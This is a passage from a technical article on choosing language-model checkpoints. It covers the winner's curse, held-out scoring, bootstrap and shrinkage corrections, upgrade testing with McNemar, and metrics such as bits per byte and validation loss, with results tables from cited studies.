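On the full test sets, the best checkpoint scored an average of 0.97 points higher than the last one. The winner's curse inflates this lead too, so even a perfect selection method would probably have gained less than 0.97 points over using the last checkpoint.

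### Three ways of choosing, compared with keeping the last checkpoint

In their other experiments, Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints on a selection set and tested them on separate questions. They compared three rules:

1. Generated accuracy keeps the checkpoint that answers the most selection questions correctly.
2. Checkpoint agreement finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints in the run, and keeps the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. It doesn't need to know the right answers.
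3. Validation loss is the average negative log-probability that a checkpoint gives to reference answers outside its training data. This rule keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

They applied these rules to 60 mathematics runs from 19 configurations, first with 32 selection examples and then with the full selection set of 305 to 313 examples. The table gives the differences in accuracy on the separate test questions, in points, with 95 percent intervals.

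| Rule | Full set compared with 32 examples | Compared with validation loss | Compared with the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| Validation loss | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) |

The data don't show that choosing a checkpoint by accuracy beats keeping the last one. Choosing by accuracy improves with more data and clearly beats choosing by validation loss, but validation loss was a weak competitor, because it chose checkpoints that were on average 0.70 points worse than the last one. A paper could truthfully report only the improvement and the win over validation loss, and readers might then assume that choosing by accuracy also beats keeping the last checkpoint.

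More selection data seems to have helped mainly by preventing bad choices. With 32 examples, the checkpoints selected by generated accuracy were on average 0.31 points worse than the last checkpoint. The shortfall shrank to 0.17 points with 128 examples and 0.07 with 256, and disappeared with the full set. The interval at 32 examples, −0.71 to 0.06, just includes zero, so the evidence that a small selection set does harm is only suggestive.

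Choosing by accuracy gained an average of 0.01 points over taking the last checkpoint. The interval around that gain makes an average gain of half a point unlikely in runs like these, but the result doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. Choosing by accuracy did better than the last checkpoint in 9 configurations and worse in 10. With only a few runs in each, it isn't clear which of these differences are real.

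The last checkpoint was hard to beat, probably in part because the learning rate fell steadily throughout these runs. It had seen the most training and had the most time to settle.

### A replication with commonsense questions

Chang and colleagues designed most of these analyses after the runs were complete, so they could have picked ones that gave clear results. They therefore trained 12 new runs on commonsense questions, using two models with two training settings each, and set the procedure before training began. They chose among each run's ten checkpoints using 32 or 1,024 selection questions, recorded the choices, and only then scored the checkpoints on 4,000 test questions.

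| Rule | 1,024 questions compared with 32 | Compared with validation loss | Compared with the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Checkpoint agreement | +0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | +1.08 (0.50 to 1.50) | +0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Validation loss | +0.42 (−0.22 to 1.13) | – | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

The pattern is the same as in mathematics. The intervals in the last column are narrower and are consistent with a gain of at most about a quarter of a point. But they come from only four configurations, so they may understate how much the result would vary with other models.

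The team also tried a larger selection set on 12 of the original GSM8K runs. Choosing by accuracy on 1,024 different questions gave results 0.40 points better than choosing with 32 (0.06 to 0.66). The gain over the last checkpoint was 0.35 points, but the interval ran from −0.36 to 1.34. A useful gain is possible, but 12 runs are too few to establish it.

All of this evidence comes from fairly small models and short runs. Each training set had fewer than 3,000 examples. The models always gave their most probable answer, so sampling added little noise to the scores. Longer runs, larger models or a learning rate that stays high could leave larger real differences between checkpoints, which would make a selection rule more useful.

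### Peaks in reinforcement learning

Scores often move more during reinforcement learning than during supervised fine-tuning, so it is tempting to keep the highest-scoring checkpoint. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a project that did this using a very small test. The project trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and scored the checkpoints on about 36 questions from each of several datasets.

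The best checkpoint, at step 750, scored 66.7 percent on TriviaQA and 41.7 percent on NQ, two collections of factual questions. When Verma tested it on 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6 and 35.0 percent, which is 11.1 and 6.7 points lower. Some neighbouring checkpoints also changed places in the ranking.

Choosing the highest scorer could explain drops of this size. On 36 questions, a score near 56 percent has a standard error of 8.3 points. The top score among ten equally good checkpoints would be too high by an average of 5.7 points if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, and by 12.7 points if their errors were independent.

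But the winner's curse may not be the only cause, because the testing conditions also seem to have changed. Two evaluations of the same model, both with 500 questions per dataset, gave overall averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent. Verma has not found the reason, but lists possible differences in the question files, the instructions for the search tool and the program that marks the answers. These could also explain part of the fall from the original peaks. In both evaluations, this version of the training method was the best of those tried.

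Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing checkpoints, because the 95 percent interval for one score is then about 4.4 points either way. That many questions would prevent errors as large as those in the project, but they aren't enough for near ties. A paired test of that size reliably detects only differences of about 4 points or more.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, more directly compared choosing a checkpoint with keeping the last one. They trained three models with at most 1 billion weights on three collections of mathematics problems, with three seeds for each combination and ten checkpoints per run. One of their selection rules chose the checkpoint with the highest average reward on a separate validation set, using eight answers to each question.

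The checkpoint chosen by validation reward scored higher than the last checkpoint in 14 of 36 comparisons on four other mathematics benchmarks, lower in 19, and the same in three. Each comparison was averaged over three seeds. Over all 36, the chosen checkpoints averaged about 0.25 points lower, which is too small a difference to show that choosing this way did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either. The validation problems were of the same kind as the training problems, while most of the tests were harder, so an advantage on the validation problems may not have carried over to the tests.

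Nguyen and colleagues propose a different rule, based on recent training rewards on the questions where the model was least certain of its answers. The checkpoints selected this way scored higher than the last checkpoint by an average of 1.5 points on MATH-500 and 2.8 points on AMC 2023. On the other two benchmarks, the average advantage was only 0.2 points.

The MATH-500 result should be read with caution, because the team used that benchmark to set the percentage of questions that the rule considers. Picking the best setting on a test inflates the score on that test, just as picking the best checkpoint does. The team did not use AMC 2023 for that choice, but it has only 50 problems, so each is worth two points. The rule may still be useful, but it should be tested on larger benchmarks that were not used to design it.

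### When choosing by score pays

Choosing by score works well when the true differences between checkpoints are large compared with the noise they don't share. Suppose the true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation *τ*, and the unshared noise has standard deviation *ν*. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(*τ*² + *ν*²), and the top scorer leads the average candidate by *m* times this amount. On average, a fraction *τ*²/(*τ*² + *ν*²) of that lead is real.

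For ten checkpoints scoring near 70 percent, tested on 500 questions with a correlation of 0.8, *ν* is 0.92 points. The table gives the average results, in points.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Winner's observed lead over the average candidate | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 0.3 |

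The real part of the gain from picking the highest scorer is measured against an average candidate, not the last checkpoint. If a model is still improving at the end of its run, the last checkpoint is better than average, so keeping it provides much of that gain without any evaluation.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* fine-tuned a model to answer questions by searching, and scored it on 3,000 questions after each pass through the training data. In the 12 runs that used only complete demonstrations, the best checkpoint scored on average 4.2 points above the first and 0.3 points above the last. Choosing a checkpoint at random could therefore have lost several points, while always keeping the last would have lost very little. Even the 0.3-point lead is probably too high, because it was measured on the same questions used to pick the best checkpoint.

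Keeping the last checkpoint is a bad rule if the model has got worse by the end. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs by reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of existing solutions. A model with half a billion weights performed best after four passes through the data, but by the seventh it solved none of the test problems on its first attempt. Training lasted ten passes, so keeping the last checkpoint would have meant keeping a useless model. The other models also collapsed when trained for too long, though at different points.

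Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers can fail in the same way. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports a run in which the validation accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed at around step 300.

Smaller declines are harder to interpret. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes two runs on GSM8K that differed only in their seeds. One peaked at step 150 of 200 and ended 3.3 points lower, while the other reached its highest score at the last step. The first model may have declined, or it may have been lucky at step 150. In another run, with a learning rate that was too high, accuracy peaked at step 30 and then fell by 10 points. The researchers attribute that fall to unstable training, and a drop this large is much harder to explain by luck.

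Choosing from more checkpoints doesn't always lead to a better choice. *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (Suo, Wang and Li, 2026) compared choosing from five checkpoints of a run with choosing from 80, using small networks that recognise emotions from electrical recordings of the brain. In the first experiment, choosing from 80 instead of five raised one network's score by 6.24 points on the recordings used for the selection. On other recordings from the same session, the score changed by −1.24 points, with an interval from −2.67 to 0.26.

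In their second experiment, Suo and colleagues trained networks on one recording session and tested how well they recognised emotions in another. On one dataset, choosing from 80 checkpoints instead of five raised the score by 8.06 points on the recordings used for the selection and by 4.47 points (1.79 to 7.25) on other recordings from the same session, so about half of the gain carried over. The checkpoints may have differed more in how well they worked on a new session, but the experiments also differed in the amount of training data and in other ways, so Suo and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

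The gain also depended on having labelled recordings from the session where the network would be used. When the researchers selected networks using recordings from a third session, increasing the number of candidates from five to 80 brought no clear improvement. A larger set of checkpoints helps only if scores on the selection questions predict which checkpoints will do well on the intended task.

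## How can the chosen checkpoint be given an unbiased score?

The simplest way to get an unbiased score for a chosen checkpoint is to test it on questions that weren't used to choose it. Developers who have no questions to spare can instead estimate how much luck has inflated the winner's score and subtract that amount.

### Choosing on one set and scoring on another

1. Before looking at any results, split the questions at random into a selection set and a held-out set. Keep questions about the same passage together.
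2. Run every candidate on the selection set, choose one, and record the choice.
3. Run the chosen checkpoint on the held-out set once, and report that score whatever it is.

The chosen checkpoint is as likely to be unlucky as lucky on questions that were held out when choosing it, so its score on them is correct on average. Chang and colleagues held out questions this way and showed that almost all of a chosen checkpoint's lead had been luck.

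Setting aside questions for the final score makes that score less precise. Suppose ten equally good checkpoints have true scores of 70 percent, the developers have 1,000 questions, and the checkpoints' results have a correlation of 0.78 with each other. If the developers use every question to choose a checkpoint and then report its score on those questions, the score will be about 1.0 point too high on average. If they choose with half the questions and score with the other half, the bias disappears, but the standard error of the reported score rises from 1.45 points to 2.05.

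The root-mean-square error combines bias and random error. It is about 1.7 points for the inflated score and 2.05 for the held-out score, so the held-out score is typically further from the truth, even though it is unbiased. It can still be the better score to publish, because random errors cancel out over many reports, while the winner's curse always raises the scores developers report for their own models.

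A held-out set uses up questions but takes little compute, because only the chosen checkpoint answers it. With ten candidates, 500 selection questions require 5,000 answers, while 500 held-out questions require 500. If new questions are easy to get, the developers can halve the standard error of the final score by quadrupling the held-out set, which takes another 1,500 answers. If the number of questions is fixed, near ties are a reason to hold out at least half of them, because picking a slightly worse checkpoint would reduce performance very little.

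To claim that the chosen checkpoint is better than the last one, the developers need to run both on the held-out set and calculate the paired difference. If the two checkpoints disagree as often as A and B, that difference has a standard error of 1.36 points on 500 questions.

A single small split can't show how much selection inflated the chosen checkpoint's score. Nello divided the 200 Italian search queries into two halves, chose among five checkpoints using retrieval scores that included only one half, and kept the other for reporting. The chosen checkpoint scored 0.3890 on the reporting half and 0.4008 on all 200 queries. The winner's curse would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference of 0.0118 is smaller than the standard error of the score on all 200 queries, which is 0.02 to 0.03.

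### Reusing the held-out set

Nello also used the reporting half to decide whether two later rounds of training had improved the model. Neither had. Two such decisions probably add little bias, but every decision that depends on held-out scores makes the held-out set more like a selection set.

Suppose a team trains ten models, properly chooses one checkpoint from each run, and then releases the one with the highest held-out score. If all ten are equally good and their results on 500 held-out questions have a correlation of 0.8, the released model's score will be 1.4 points too high on average. Using those questions to choose among ten checkpoints from the start would have produced the same bias.

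Two methods proposed in 2015 limit how much developers can learn each time they test against held-out questions. The reusable holdout, from Dwork and colleagues, returns the score on the development data unless the held-out score clearly differs from it, in which case it returns the held-out score with some random noise added. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for public competitions, announces a new best score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. A team with few decisions to make can instead save one set of questions for the final score.

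### Correcting the score by resampling

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct the winner's score without setting any questions aside. They designed the method for public leaderboards, but it also works for a set of checkpoints. It is a variant of the paired bootstrap, applied to all the candidates at once:

1. Draw a random set of *m* questions. The default for *m* is *N*^0.9, rounded down, where *N* is the number of questions in the benchmark. For 500 questions, that is 268.
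2. Rank the candidates on the drawn questions. Take the winner's score on these questions and subtract its score on the full benchmark. The result is its excess.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 several thousand times and average the excesses.
4. Multiply the average by √(*m*/*N*), because scores on the full benchmark are less noisy than scores on *m* questions.
5. Subtract the result from the top score on the full benchmark.

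The resamples are smaller than the benchmark because some of the observed gap between two checkpoints is luck. If two checkpoints are equally good but one happens to lead by a point, the leader also tends to win in full-size resamples. This makes the checkpoints look less closely matched than they are, so the estimated excess is too small. Smaller resamples are noisier, so the accidental lead matters less.

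For A and B, *m* is 501. The bell-curve approximation gives an average excess of 0.36 points for the winner. Multiplying by √(501/1,000) reduces this to 0.26, so A's corrected score is about 70.9 percent instead of 71.2. Full-size resamples would give a correction of only 0.17 points. Both corrections assume that A and B were the only candidates.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two simulated models whose true scores are 50.0 and 50.5 percent. The models answer 500 questions with unrelated results, and the worse model wins 43.4 percent of the time. The winning score averages 51.51 percent, but the winner's true score averages 50.28. The winning score is therefore inflated by 1.23 points, more than twice the true gap between the models. The correction reduces the inflation to 0.22 points. Two checkpoints from one run would show less inflation, because they tend to get the same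 questions right and wrong.

### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 14 benchmarks by randomly splitting each one in half 200 times. For each split, they picked the top-scoring model on one half, corrected its score using only that half, and compared the corrected score with the model's score on the other half. The correction reduced the absolute mean error, averaged over the benchmarks, from 2.38 points to 0.73. The uncorrected errors would be smaller on the full benchmarks, because halving the number of questions multiplies the inflation by about 1.4.

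The correction sometimes subtracts too much, especially when the leader is clearly ahead. In a simulation where the two models' true scores were 10 points apart, the real inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. With resamples of only 41 questions, it subtracted 0.82, because samples that small often don't show a real gap.

The correction also overshot in some of the split-half tests. On a pooled set of LiveBench tasks, the winner's score was 0.24 points too high before the correction and 0.61 too low after it. On Tau2 Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks, the score went from 4.35 points too high to 1.59 too low. On LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks, however, the correction was too small, and the score went from 7.83 points too high to 3.22 too high. A correction estimated from so few questions is very uncertain.

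The exact exponent in the formula for *m* matters little when checkpoints are nearly tied. When the simulated models' true scores spanned only two standard errors, any exponent between 0.4 and 0.9 gave an accuracy within 8 percent of the best.

Xu and colleagues analysed 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified. Two tied for first at 79.2 percent, and the correction lowered both to 78.3. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, but seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. They advise developers to claim a new record only when the lead is larger than the inflation.

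That is a rough guide, because the previous leader's score was inflated too. A paired test is more direct, and here it supports their caution. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four of the 500 tasks. Even if a new leader had solved four tasks that the old one missed, and had missed none that the old one solved, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.125.

The resamples also show how uncertain the ranking is. For each system, Xu and colleagues count how often it finishes in each position, then drop the highest and lowest 10 percent of its finishes. The remaining interval runs from first to sixth place for both leaders. They then group neighbouring systems whose intervals all share at least one position, which puts 13 systems in the top group. If the intervals cover 95 percent of the resamples instead of 80, the top group has 24 systems.

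How often a system finishes first depends partly on the size of the resamples, so a system that finishes first in 30 percent of them does not have a 30 percent chance of being the best. A beats B in about 81 percent of resamples of 501 questions and about 90 percent of resamples of 1,000.

### Shrinkage towards the group average

Shrinkage moves every candidate's score part of the way towards the group average. It keeps only the share of each candidate's lead or deficit that is likely to be real, using the same *τ* (the spread of true scores) and *ν* (the unshared noise) as in the last section:

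corrected score = group average + *τ*²/(*τ*² + *ν*²) × (observed score − group average).

Suppose ten checkpoints average 70 percent on 500 questions, the best one scores 72.1 percent, and the standard deviation of their observed scores is 1.36 points. With a correlation of 0.8, *ν* is 0.92 points, so *τ*² is about 1.36² − 0.92² = 1.0. The fraction is then 0.54, and the best checkpoint's corrected score is 70 + 0.54 × 2.1 = 71.1 percent.

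If the true scores follow a bell curve with that spread, picking the highest corrected score adds no bias, because the formula already accounts for luck. But ten checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the model is still improving, it makes more sense to shrink the scores towards a rising trend line than towards one average.

Xu and colleagues compared shrinkage with other corrections on 100 simulated benchmarks that resembled SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the errors in the winner's score, in points. Repeated splitting measures how much the winner's score drops between random halves of the benchmark and averages the drop over 200 splits. It then scales the average to the full benchmark and subtracts it from the winner's score.

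| Correction | Remaining bias | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Bootstrap, full-size resamples | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Bootstrap, smaller resamples | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Repeated splitting removed the most bias, but its corrections varied more from one simulated benchmark to another, so its total error was slightly larger than the smaller-resample bootstrap's. Even the best method lowered total error by only about a fifth, because no correction removes the ordinary noise in a score.

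Shrinkage probably did badly because it fitted a single distribution to 173 systems of very different ability. When scores vary that widely, a high score looks like mostly ability rather than luck, even if the leaders are almost tied. Late checkpoints from one run are more alike, so shrinkage may work better for them, but the simulation doesn't test that.

### Allowing for the fact that A won

In *Inference on Winners* (2024), the economists Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey instead compare the result only with other evaluations that the same candidate would have won.

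An ordinary interval for the difference between A and B uses the whole bell curve of possible leads. The conditional calculation uses only the part above zero, where A wins. Its estimate is the true difference for which half of A's winning leads would exceed the observed 1.2 points. That difference is about 1.0 points, which gives A a corrected score of 71.1 percent. The conditional 95 percent interval for the difference is −1.9 to 3.1 points, compared with an ordinary interval of −0.7 to 3.1.

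The lower end moves so far because a worse checkpoint sometimes wins, usually narrowly. In a very close contest, the effect is extreme. If A had won 47 discordant questions and B 45, the lower end would be about −17 points, which is absurd for two checkpoints that disagree on only 92 of 1,000 questions. Andrews and his co-authors therefore propose a hybrid interval that cannot extend so far. Xu and colleagues point out that conditional methods also need a new derivation for each way of choosing, whereas the bootstrap can just repeat the choice.

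With only two candidates, the choice of correction method hardly matters. If earlier runs suggest that true differences between checkpoints have a standard deviation of half a point, shrinkage corrects A's score to 70.7 percent. The three corrected scores lie between 70.7 and 71.1 percent, a spread much smaller than the 1.4-point standard error of A's score.

### When developers search for candidates using the benchmark

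The candidates discussed so far existed before anyone saw the benchmark results. Developers also search for better prompts by trying some, looking at the scores and writing new ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this adaptive benchmarking in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They distinguish the score of the winning configuration from the average score of the configurations that repeated searches would return. A developer releasing one checkpoint needs to know that checkpoint's own true score, while the average is more useful for comparing two search methods.

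Their reporting method, SIREN, starts after the search has ended:

1. Fix the shortlist of configurations, and take a pool of questions that the search did not use.
2. Split the pool at random into two halves.
3. Give each configuration a weight based on its score on the first half, with higher weights for higher scores.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the configurations' scores on the second half.
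5. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.

The weights are proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the share of correct answers and *T* controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. To get a confidence interval, Zhang and colleagues estimate how much each question affects the final figure, both directly and through the weights. They then randomly vary those contributions instead of rerunning the whole procedure for each resample.

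The method uses weights because simply choosing the winner makes its intervals unreliable near ties. In a simulation with two configurations and 500 questions, the winner often changed from one split to the next, and the interval formula did not account for that variation. Intervals meant to contain the procedure's average score 95 percent of the time did so only 89.8 percent of the time in the worst cases, where the true gap was roughly 4 to 5 points. With smooth weights, they did so between 93.7 and 96.0 percent of the time.

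Another simulation compared a team that tried 50 configurations with one that tried three, when every configuration had the same true score. The team that searched more appeared to win 94 percent of the time, because its best score on 500 questions was inflated by an average of 4.0 points, compared with about 1.5 for the other team. In a related test with 50 equally good configurations, the ordinary 95 percent interval around the best score lay entirely above the true score in about half of the trials.

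The results with real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using two search methods and four budgets, for a total of 176 cases. The winner's score exceeded a common reference by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of that reference.

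But the reference was the expected score under SIREN's weighting rule. In these experiments *T* was 1, so a configuration that scored 40 percent got only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scored 30 percent. The reference was therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist, and a winner's margin over that average can reflect better performance as well as luck.

Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with the expected result of its own rule. By this measure, the average error was +0.22 points for the winner's score and −0.05 for SIREN, and the average absolute errors were nearly equal, at 0.22 and 0.24. Both methods were right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of the 176 cases. This comparison may understate the error in the winner's score, because the "fresh" data were redrawn from the same pool of questions. If the winner did well on that whole pool by chance, its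 score on the redrawn data would be inflated too.

SIREN is a reasonable way to report the performance of a search procedure that developers will run again. If they are about to release a single checkpoint, a held-out score or a bootstrap correction estimates that checkpoint's performance more directly.

### Does an update beat the chosen checkpoint?

After choosing a checkpoint, developers often train it further and then have to decide whether to replace it with the new version. They already have the old version's results on the selection questions, but those results are inflated. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that in this comparison the inflation makes developers less likely to switch to a new version that is no better.

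The estimated gain is the update's score minus the old version's score. If luck raised the old version's score by a point, an equally good update without that luck would appear a point worse on average. When developers compare a newly chosen checkpoint with the last one in its run, the bias instead favours the chosen checkpoint, which is the one they want to promote.

Reusing the old results also saves work. Suppose the selection set has 256 questions and the developers can generate only 256 new answers. They can run the update on all the selection questions and get 256 paired results. With fresh questions, they would have to run both versions, so they would get only 128 pairs.

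Chen and Li use the one-sided exact McNemar test because only an improvement would justify an upgrade. If the update fixes 12 questions and breaks 4, the p-value is 0.038, below the 0.05 threshold, and the developers accept it. If it fixes 11 and breaks 5, the p-value is 0.105 and they keep the old version.

A score that is too low on average does not guarantee few false upgrades, so Chen and Li prove that guarantee separately. When exactly one of the two versions gets a question right, switching the win from the old version to the update makes the test more likely to accept the update. It also lowers the old version's selection score, so the developers would have been less likely to choose that version. The test is therefore less likely to accept the update in cases where the old version was chosen than across all cases. If the update is no better than the old version, the test accepts it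 at most 5 percent of the time, however strongly the candidates' results are correlated.

The proof has several conditions:

- Each answer is right or wrong, and the same scoring rule applies in the selection and the later test.
- The questions are independent draws from one population.
- The developers chose the checkpoint with the highest score and had a fixed rule for ties.
- They fixed the training recipe, data and random seeds for the update without using the selection results.

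Developers can easily break the last condition, that the update must not depend on the selection results. If they notice that the old version fails many geometry questions in the selection set and add geometry to the next round of training, the update may have an unfair advantage on those questions. Chen and Li give an example in which this dependence makes the guarantee fail. The guarantee also covers only one update at a time, so the risk of at least one false upgrade grows over a long series of updates.

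The method was tested on small updates to Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each of the 112 cases involved choosing among three checkpoints using 256 questions, then deciding whether to accept an update. By design, half of the updates used helpful training, and the rest used training meant to cause forgetting or overfitting. One task was Banking77, which involves classifying bank customers' requests, and the other was producing inflected forms of words. On the second task, the reuse method added some fresh pairs, with a budget of 334 answers. The fresh comparison had the same budget and a threshold adjusted to make it less cautious.

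| | Banking77 | Word inflection |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates accepted, reuse | 22 of 24 | 26 of 32 |
| Helpful updates accepted, fresh | 21 of 24 | 28 of 32 |
| Harmful updates accepted, reuse | 0 of 24 | 1 of 32 |
| Harmful updates accepted, fresh | 0 of 24 | 0 of 32 |
| Final accuracy, reuse minus fresh (points) | 0.23 (−0.90 to 1.36) | −0.22 (−0.72 to 0.27) |

The one "harmful" update that the reuse method accepted scored 1.86 points higher on the separate test questions. Both methods blocked bad updates well, but the experiments don't show that either improves final accuracy. The helpful updates typically gained 10 to 12 points, enough for even the fresh comparison to detect most of them with fewer pairs.

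Reuse had a clearer advantage in stopping early. An audit can end as soon as no possible result on the remaining questions would change the decision. The old version's stored results help because the update can't fix a question that the old version already got right. On Banking77, stopping early would have saved an average of 96 of the 256 new answers with reuse and 48 with the fresh comparison. Chen and Li calculated these savings from complete sets of results and did not measure running time or cost.

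In 112 earlier word-inflection cases, reuse accepted 99 updates and the fresh comparison accepted 86. Final accuracy was 1.03 points higher with reuse (0.31 to 1.75). But this analysis was retrospective, and every update had improved accuracy on the test questions, so a method that accepted more updates was bound to look better.

The old version's luck matters most when the true gain is small. In these experiments, reuse understated the gain by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 points. Under Chen and Li's approximation, when the budget equals the size of the selection set, reuse detects more real gains than fresh questions only if this understatement is less than about 29 percent of the true gain. With 256 selection questions, the true gain would therefore have to be at least 4 to 6 points. If the true gain is only a point or two, reuse still protects against a false upgrade, but fresh questions are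 more likely to detect the improvement.

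## Can another metric or way of judging separate nearly tied checkpoints?

Marking an answer right or wrong discards much of the information in it. Suppose further training raises the probability that B assigns to the right option on a four-option multiple-choice question from 5 to 30 percent. If B assigns 35 percent to another option, its answer is still wrong and its score doesn't change. If the right option then gains a few more points and overtakes the other one, B gets a full mark, so its accuracy rises after the small improvement but not after the large one.

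A continuous score uses the probability itself. To calculate bits per byte, developers take the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a checkpoint gives to the text of the correct answer, then divide by the number of bytes in the answer (in plain English text, one per character). If a checkpoint gives a four-character answer a probability of 1/16, the score is 4 bits divided by 4 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. If the probability doubles to 1/8, the score falls to 0.75, so lower is better. The checkpoint doesn't have to generate an answer, so the score has no answer-sampling noise.

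### The signal-to-noise ratio

Heineman and colleagues, who measured step-to-step noise in late checkpoints, also proposed a way to tell which benchmarks and metrics are useful during development:

- Signal is the highest score minus the lowest in a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute, divided by the group's average score.
- Noise is the step-to-step noise in one run, again measured as a share of the average score.
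- The signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second.

If the models in a group score between 60 and 68 percent and average 64, the signal is the 8-point range divided by 64, or 12.5 percent. If the last checkpoints of a run also average 64, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the noise is 1.6 divided by 64, or 2.5 percent, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 5.

The team tested the ratio on a common decision in pretraining, which collection of text to train on. Using models of several sizes trained on 25 collections, they checked whether small models ranked the collections in the same order as models with 1 billion weights. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of collections that both sizes put in the same order, so guessing would give 50 percent. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio predicted decision accuracy fairly well (*R*² = 0.63), while neither signal nor noise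 alone did.

Their first remedy was to replace each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte. The table gives the ratio for models with 1 billion weights and the decision accuracy, in percent, of using models with 150 million weights to predict the larger models' ranking.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
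|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| Average of 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0 | 83.7 |

The largest gains came on mathematics and programming, which models this small can hardly do. When nearly every answer is wrong, accuracy provides very little information, but the probability of the right answer can still rise. Switching metrics would probably help less with checkpoints that already solve 70 percent of the problems. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also found smoother trends with bits per byte than with accuracy, again for small models (up to 1.5 billion weights).

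The second remedy was to average each model's score over its last few checkpoints. This raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9 to 71.3 percent when the predictions came from models with 60 million weights. The change was less than a point on most single benchmarks. *DETER* (2026), which compares ways of keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model during pretraining, likewise averages the loss on test answers over four checkpoints from the last tenth of training. Averaging helps to compare training runs but doesn't help to choose between checkpoints within a run.

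For the third remedy, the team ranked the parts of each benchmark by signal-to-noise ratio and kept only those with the highest ratios. Using 16 MMLU subjects instead of the full set raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Using six parts of AutoBencher, the collection of machine-written questions, raised it by 5 points. These gains may be slightly inflated, because the team plotted results for subsets of every size before singling out these two.

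A low ratio might also be a sign of faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5 percent of questions, 10 were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subjects, so chance alone would put about seven there. Dropping subjects also has a drawback, because if law is dropped, a checkpoint could get worse at it without the score changing.

None of these tests involved choosing a checkpoint within a run, where the ratio can mislead because it counts the differences between a run's last checkpoints as noise. Bits per byte gets a high ratio partly because it barely changes from one late checkpoint to the next. That stability is useful for comparing training data, but it is no evidence that bits per byte can separate A from B. To tell whether A's lower bits per byte is more than luck, the developers would still need the paired standard error across questions.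 They would also need some reason to think that lower bits per byte means better answers.

### Why validation loss can pick a worse checkpoint

Validation loss, the traditional way to choose a checkpoint, is closely related to bits per byte. Every token of the reference answers contributes to it, so even a small set of examples yields a lot of data.

In the fine-tuning runs of Chang and colleagues, this metric picked checkpoints that were on average 0.7 to 1 point less accurate than the last checkpoint. Noise doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because using about ten times as many examples hardly improved the choice in the mathematics runs. But on 12 GSM8K runs with 1,024 selection questions, the shortfall was only 0.10 points, and the interval ran from 0.97 points worse to 1.36 points better.

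One cause is overconfidence. Suppose an early checkpoint answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on 70 of them and 0.3 on the other 30. A later checkpoint gives the right answer 0.98 on 74 questions and 0.02 on 26. Using natural logarithms, the losses are

early: 0.70 × 0.357 + 0.30 × 1.204 ≈ 0.61

late: 0.74 × 0.020 + 0.26 × 3.912 ≈ 1.03.

The later checkpoint is 4 points more accurate, but its loss is much higher because the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The later checkpoint is better if users see only the answers, but the early one may be better if they rely on the stated probabilities.

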